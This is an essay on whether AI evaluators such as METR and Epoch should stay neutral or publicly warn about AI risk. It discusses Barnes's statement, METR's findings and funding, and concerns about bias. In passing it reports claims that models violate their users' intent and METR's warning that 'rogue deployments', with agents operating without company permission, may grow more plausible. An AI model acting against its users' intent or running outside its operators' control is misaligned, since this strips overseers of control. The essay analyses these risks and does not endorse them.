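Pielke objects to scientists who present their political preferences as if they followed from the science alone, but not to open advocacy. He points out that facts can settle a decision when people share a goal. If a tornado is approaching, everyone in the building wants to survive, so they only need to know where it's heading. In a dispute about abortion, more facts rarely bring agreement, because people have different values. Barnes treats AI more like the tornado. Her critics could answer that nobody has yet shown where AI is heading, and that people disagree about how much risk is worth taking for faster medical research or economic growth.

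The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, aims to be policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. It can tell governments how much warming to expect from different levels of emissions, but not which level to choose. It has published alarming findings under this rule, so an organization can warn without prescribing a policy.

The IPCC's rule is harder to apply to AI. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, governments set a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and the IPCC can report what it would take to meet that goal. Governments have no comparable agreement on how much risk from AI is too much. An AI evaluator that followed the rule could report that a company's progress had doubled in speed, but it would have no agreed limit for judging whether that was too fast.

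### The case for neutrality

People who disagree about AI can use the same figures if neither side thinks the evaluator is campaigning. The Senate hearing offers some evidence for this. Josh Hawley wanted strict liability for developers, while the White House preferred voluntary commitments. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, but several senators backed Painter's request for more public reporting of incidents. Disclosure is easier to support than liability, though, so METR's reputation may have had little to do with their support.

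Neutrality may also reduce the temptation to skew results. If METR officially campaigned for a slowdown, evidence that AI was progressing slowly would weaken its campaign. Its researchers might then scrutinize that evidence more closely than evidence of rapid progress. Small choices about which runs to exclude or which estimate to put in the headline could skew the results even if no one invented data.

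But researchers can have the same bias without saying anything in public. Someone who privately expects a catastrophe has a reason to find alarming results convincing, whether or not their employer campaigns. If they keep quiet, readers don't know to look for the bias. Epoch partly addresses this by letting its staff disclose their opinions while the organization stays neutral. Open data and outside checks, however, protect the results better than either silence or disclosure.

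### The case for warning

Evaluators who see evidence of danger before anyone else should warn people about it, just as a meter reader who smells gas in a building should tell the people inside. The case for warning is strongest when the evidence is secret. METR can publish its time-horizon data and let readers draw their own conclusions, but they can't do this with the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment of the company. Unless METR tells readers how worrying it found that evidence, they may never know.

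Kokotajlo and others already warn about AI, partly on the basis of METR's figures, but they haven't seen everything METR has. That is a reason for METR to warn about AI too, rather than leave the job to them. Haggstrom had been saying much the same as Barnes for years, but he thought her words carried far more weight because she had access to what is happening at the companies.

Silence also affects what people believe. Barnes was responding to people who assume that AI can't be very dangerous because experts must be handling the risks. METR's existence could encourage this assumption, because someone who knows that an independent group tests the leading models may take the absence of a warning as a sign that the models are safe.

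The best objection is that METR's expertise doesn't cover everything in Barnes's statement. Her claim that models regularly violate their users' intent is close to what METR studies. Her claim about extinction is a forecast, and METR's evidence is relevant to it but far from sufficient. Her claim that society should slow down also depends on how much people would lose by waiting, which METR doesn't measure. Someone who expects AI to cure their disease might weigh the delay very differently. Readers may still give all her claims the authority that METR earned by measuring software tasks.

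I think this justifies separating the claims, but not staying silent. METR already issues official warnings that don't prescribe a policy. In its June 2026 progress report, METR highlighted the conclusion that more robust "rogue deployments", in which agents operate without the company's permission, would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. This warning helps companies and governments know what to prepare for, and people can later check whether it was right. It is better for named individuals to call for a slower pace, as Barnes did, unless METR also studies the downsides of slowing down.

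METR can't fully control whether people take a measurement as a warning. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, wrote that METR "has warned" that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year before. ETV Bharat attributed the same finding to "an analysis". "Warned" had some basis, because METR had also expressed concern that AI's help in improving AI could compound. But METR had given several reasons why it might be overstating the acceleration, and "warned" makes the finding sound more certain than it was.

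### The slowdown result

METR's 2025 trial, in which AI made experienced programmers slower, is a useful test of its reporting. METR published the result even though it pleased people who thought AI was overhyped and was awkward for anyone trying to convince the public that AI was becoming dangerously capable. METR (2025) later described the "tricky balance" of preventing predictable misinterpretations of such a surprising finding without distorting it to fit METR's own worldview.

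One such case is only limited evidence that an evaluator is unbiased. Suppose an unbiased evaluator would always publish an unwelcome result, and a biased one would do so half the time. Someone who began with a 50% belief that METR was unbiased should raise it to about 67% after seeing the trial. A second unwelcome result would raise it to 80%, if the two decisions to publish were independent. METR arguably published a second one in March 2026, when it reported that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code by recent agents that had passed a well-known benchmark's automatic tests.

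The slowdown result may also have been less unwelcome to METR than it looks. People who fear AI have reason to be glad if it's less useful than expected, and publishing a surprising result can win an evaluator credit for honesty. More importantly, outsiders see only what METR publishes. If METR announced every major study in advance, with the main analysis it planned to run, outsiders would notice if a result never appeared and could test METR's reporting much better.

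In its February 2026 progress report, METR told supporters that new data from its second trial suggested "material acceleration" from recent models, then described the problems with its method. In its detailed post, METR called the data only very weak evidence for the size of the change. These statements are compatible, but someone who read only the first would come away more confident. The difference could just as easily come from summarizing as from bias.

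### Epoch and Mechanize

In 2025, Epoch's co-founder and associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, and three other employees left to start Mechanize, a company that creates data to help AI automate work. Some people concerned about AI safety were dismayed. They had hoped Epoch's research would help society prepare for AI, and they saw the departures as a sign that it had been helping to advance AI.

Sevilla thinks people who know more about AI will make better decisions on average. One objection was that Epoch's staff know far more about AI than most people, yet several of them had just done something the critics considered a terrible mistake. A few decisions can't refute a claim about averages, and calling this one a mistake assumes an answer to the question on which Epoch is neutral. But the objection does show that better information won't necessarily bring people closer to agreement. Unlike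 those staff, Epoch co-founder Marius Hobbhahn left to start Apollo Research and work on AI safety.

Epoch AI responded that it isn't a company incubator and considers it natural for staff with different beliefs to leave for other projects. It also said it might negotiate a fair price with departing staff who wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch. This creates a possible conflict of interest. An employee planning to start a company could steer Epoch's research towards what that company would need, though the departures alone don't show that this happened.

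The case is good evidence that neutral research can have effects that aren't neutral. A study of what limits AI progress is useful both to a government that wants to prepare and to a company that wants to remove the limits. But the case is very weak evidence that Epoch's figures are biased. Critics would have to show that Epoch had distorted estimates, or that its errors tended to favor one side.

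### Evaluators from one community

Witkin objects that most of the people METR timed came from its own professional network, and he thinks METR's chart succeeded partly because it gave "a sheen of rigor to a widely accepted narrative". If everyone who might check a result already expects it to be true, they may not look very hard for mistakes.

METR and Epoch both have ties to the AI safety community. METR shares a coworking space with other AI safety groups. Epoch lists about $50 million in large donations with stated amounts. About $48 million of that came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization that also funds a lot of AI safety research. When a few funders and a small circle of colleagues support most of the work in a field, people may be reluctant to pursue questions that this group considers unimportant.

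But members of this community don't all think alike. Epoch's former staff have founded companies with nearly opposite aims, and METR's researchers have given odds of an intelligence explosion that differ at least tenfold. Members may still share assumptions that outsiders would question, such as that automated AI research is the most important thing to watch for. This could help explain why METR studies software and AI research much more closely than nursing or law.

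A shared outlook can explain why people missed an error, but critics still have to show that there was one. Witkin points to specific weaknesses in METR's tasks and in its figures for how long they take humans, and readers can judge those without considering METR's social ties. METR's forecasts also give little support to the suspicion that it exaggerates, since most of the forecasts that have missed so far were too low.

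Outside checks of METR's calculations can't settle this, because they rely on METR's own tasks and times. METR could test this better by letting sceptics such as Witkin help choose the next set of tasks and recruit the people to be timed on them. Both sides could write down beforehand which results would change their minds.
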